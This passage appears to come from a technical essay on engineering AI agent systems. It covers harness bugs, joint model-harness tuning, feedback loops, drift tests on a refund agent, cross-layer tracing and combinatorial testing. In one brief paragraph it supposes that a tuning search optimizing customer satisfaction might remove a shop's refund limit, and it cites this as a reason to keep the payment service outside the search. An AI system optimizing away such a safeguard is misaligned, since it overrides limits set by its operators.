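With the harness, success fell by 47.5 points from the earlier model version to the later one. The model's own decline accounts for 34.5 points. The other 13 come from the harness, which lowered the earlier version's success by 4 points and the later version's by 17, although the harness's code hadn't changed.

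Part of the problem was an ordinary bug. The harness looked for completed actions under the wrong name, so after the model cleaned a sponge, the harness kept directing it to find and clean one. The earlier model finished the task anyway. The later model could finish in 14 turns without the harness but hit the 50-turn limit with it. Testing only the earlier model with the harness on this task would not have revealed the bug.

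Training both models together on the result of each attempt produced a success rate of 97.0%, compared with 89.5% for training only the task model. This result and the WHALE results are good evidence that joint tuning can help. But all these experiments used tasks that a program could score. A developer who tunes two parts together may also have to repeat the tuning when either one changes.

Joint tuning also needs a fixed boundary. WHALE's search could rewrite prompts, tool formats and stopping rules, but not the program that judged the answers. The shop could likewise tune its model and harness together while keeping the payment service out of the search. Otherwise, a search that optimizes for customer satisfaction might remove the refund limit.

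### Loops between sensible decisions

Adjustments that are each sensible can be harmful in combination. Kawadia and Kumar simulated 18 radio nodes in a line, passing data from one end to the other. Each node adjusted its speed to the signal, sending 11 megabits per second to a node less than 100 metres away but only 2 megabits per second near the limit of 250 metres. A separate rule chose the route with the fewest hops. That route used long hops, which had weak signals and low speeds, so the network delivered only 226 kilobits per second. It delivered 455 kilobits per second when the nodes could use only short, fast hops.

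Their second simulation contained a loop. Every 15 seconds, each node adjusted its transmission power to reach a target number of neighbours. Every 90 seconds, the network adjusted that target according to how much data was getting through. At low power the network was disconnected, so the target rose. The nodes connected and data flowed, until higher power caused too much interference. The target then fell until the network was disconnected again, and the cycle repeated.

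Kawadia and Kumar recommend running interacting adjustments at different speeds. This often makes them stable, but it didn't prevent the oscillation here. They admit that they contrived these cases, so the simulations show what can happen but don't measure how often it does.

The refund agent could develop a similar loop. Suppose the harness compacts the history sooner whenever token costs rise. Min and colleagues found that agents tend to repeat earlier calls after compaction. Those repeated calls raise costs, so the harness compacts even sooner. An engineer can look for such loops by drawing an arrow from each setting or measurement to everything it affects. Here the arrows run from the compaction threshold to repeated calls, then to costs, and back to the threshold. If no single team owns all three, nobody will notice the loop unless someone draws the whole diagram.

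### A test for hidden dependencies

A diagram shows only the dependencies somebody has thought of. To find others, an engineer can change one layer, hold the rest constant and look for effects elsewhere. Suppose the shop wants to save tokens by shortening the order record its lookup tool returns. The old record gives every delivery status with its date, while the new one lists each status once, alphabetically and without dates.

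The engineer starts by listing what each neighbouring component relies on in the record. The harness needs the order total for its policy check, the memory layer copies parts of the record into notes, and the model uses the status to judge claims about missing parcels. She overlooks the dates. The new record passes the schema check because the status field still contains text.

She then prepares 200 test conversations and keeps everything constant except the record. That includes the model version, the prompt, the stored notes and a copy of the shop's database. Before trying the new record, she runs the old system twice to measure how much its results vary between identical runs. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a piece of database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but one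 rerun can't distinguish that from chance.

To compare the runs, she can use a statistic from *RADE* (2026). Let $g(x)$ be the type of outcome in conversation $x$: pay, refuse, ask a question or hand over to a human. The drift between two versions is

$$D = P\left[g_{\text{old}}(x) \ne g_{\text{new}}(x)\right].$$

Suppose her results are as follows.

| Conversations | Number | Outcomes that differ between two runs of the old system | Outcomes that differ between old and new |
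|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parcels | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| All others | 180 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 200 | 12 | 18 |

The total drift rises from 6% to 9%, which could easily be chance. The change appears only among the missing parcels. *CASPER* (2026) recommends comparing groups of related cases in this way, because single cases are too noisy and an overall score is too coarse.

An engineer who looks at many groups will sometimes find a difference by chance, so she should repeat the 20 conversations about missing parcels, perhaps ten times with each record. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements in which running each case once missed 42% of the cases that had reliably changed. The paper's own study compared successive OpenAI models by running each of 900 test items 50 times per model. Up to 8.3% of items became reliably worse, even where the average improved.

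She also compares what the drift statistic leaves out, such as refund amounts, the number of tool calls and the notes the agent stores.

When she reads the nine conversations, she finds that each record contains both "delivered" and "lost". In some cases, the courier reported a parcel lost and later delivered it. In others, the courier marked it delivered by mistake and then corrected this to lost. Only the second group of customers should get a refund, but without dates the two kinds of record are identical. This is the problem Shen describes, and here changing the tool is enough to fix it.

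The engineer adds a rule to the tool's contract that every status must have a date, and the schema can enforce it. She also adds the nine conversations to the regression tests, which the shop reruns after later changes. Some surprises can't be prevented by a rule that code can check. If the shorter record had made the agent's replies curt, for example, a regression test might be the only protection.

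### Following one request through every layer

The engineer could read nine conversations by hand, but not thousands. With cross-layer tracing, each customer request gets one identifier, and every layer logs its own data under that identifier. The trace can include the model version and server, the exact prompt after compaction, the checks the call passed, and the tool's result. The engineer can then search for what the failed requests have in common.

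Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, propose shared monitoring of this kind to detect anomalies that span several layers and that engineers would miss if they monitored each layer separately. For example, a shift in the data may lower a model's confidence and then change its decisions. Their chapter sets out research problems and does not test a monitoring system, but the faults at Anthropic in 2025 suggest why shared monitoring would help. If privacy rules allowed it, a trace linking bad replies to the type of server could have pointed engineers to the routing error sooner.

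A trace shows only that two things occurred together, so the engineer still has to restore the dates and rerun the conversations to confirm a cause. The trace also contains only what somebody decided to record, and a company that rents a model usually can't record the batch size or the server's software version.

Xing and Lin warn against rigid module boundaries that hide dependencies, but layers can be kept separate without hiding their dependencies. Engineers can read a trace of every layer while the components still communicate only through their interfaces. This visibility conflicts with separation only if a component starts to use the trace as input, which would create an undeclared dependency like the one Sculley and colleagues found when engineers used another model's logs.

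### Combinations that nobody tests

Changing one layer at a time can't reveal a fault that needs two changes at once. Suppose an agent system has ten components with three versions each. The number of complete configurations is

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049.$$

Changing one component at a time from a starting configuration takes only 21 tests, including a test of the starting configuration itself. Testing every change to one or two components takes 201 tests and leaves 58,848 configurations untested. Even those 201 tests require 402,000 conversations if each configuration is run on 200 conversations, ten times each.

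Engineers can run fewer tests by changing many components in each one. In a system of ten components with three versions each, there are 405 ways to pair a version of one component with a version of another, and 15 well-chosen configurations include all of them. But those 15 miss at least 1,440 of the 3,240 possible combinations of versions from three components, because each configuration contains only 120. If a configuration fails, the engineer must also run more tests to find the combination responsible.

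*RTP-LLM* (2026) describes how Alibaba tests its serving software. Alibaba chooses tests according to what depends on the changed component, such as particular models, number formats and ways of dividing work among chips, and runs a broader set before each release. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the first choice relies on known dependencies, so it can miss failures caused by hidden ones. The broader tests and traces from a gradual release have to catch those failures.

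The shop can also reduce the number of combinations it runs. If it releases all ten components as one fixed set, customers encounter only that combination, and the shop can run its 200 conversations and ten repeats on it alone. The other 59,048 combinations matter only when somebody changes a component outside the release process, as a model provider can do without telling the shop.
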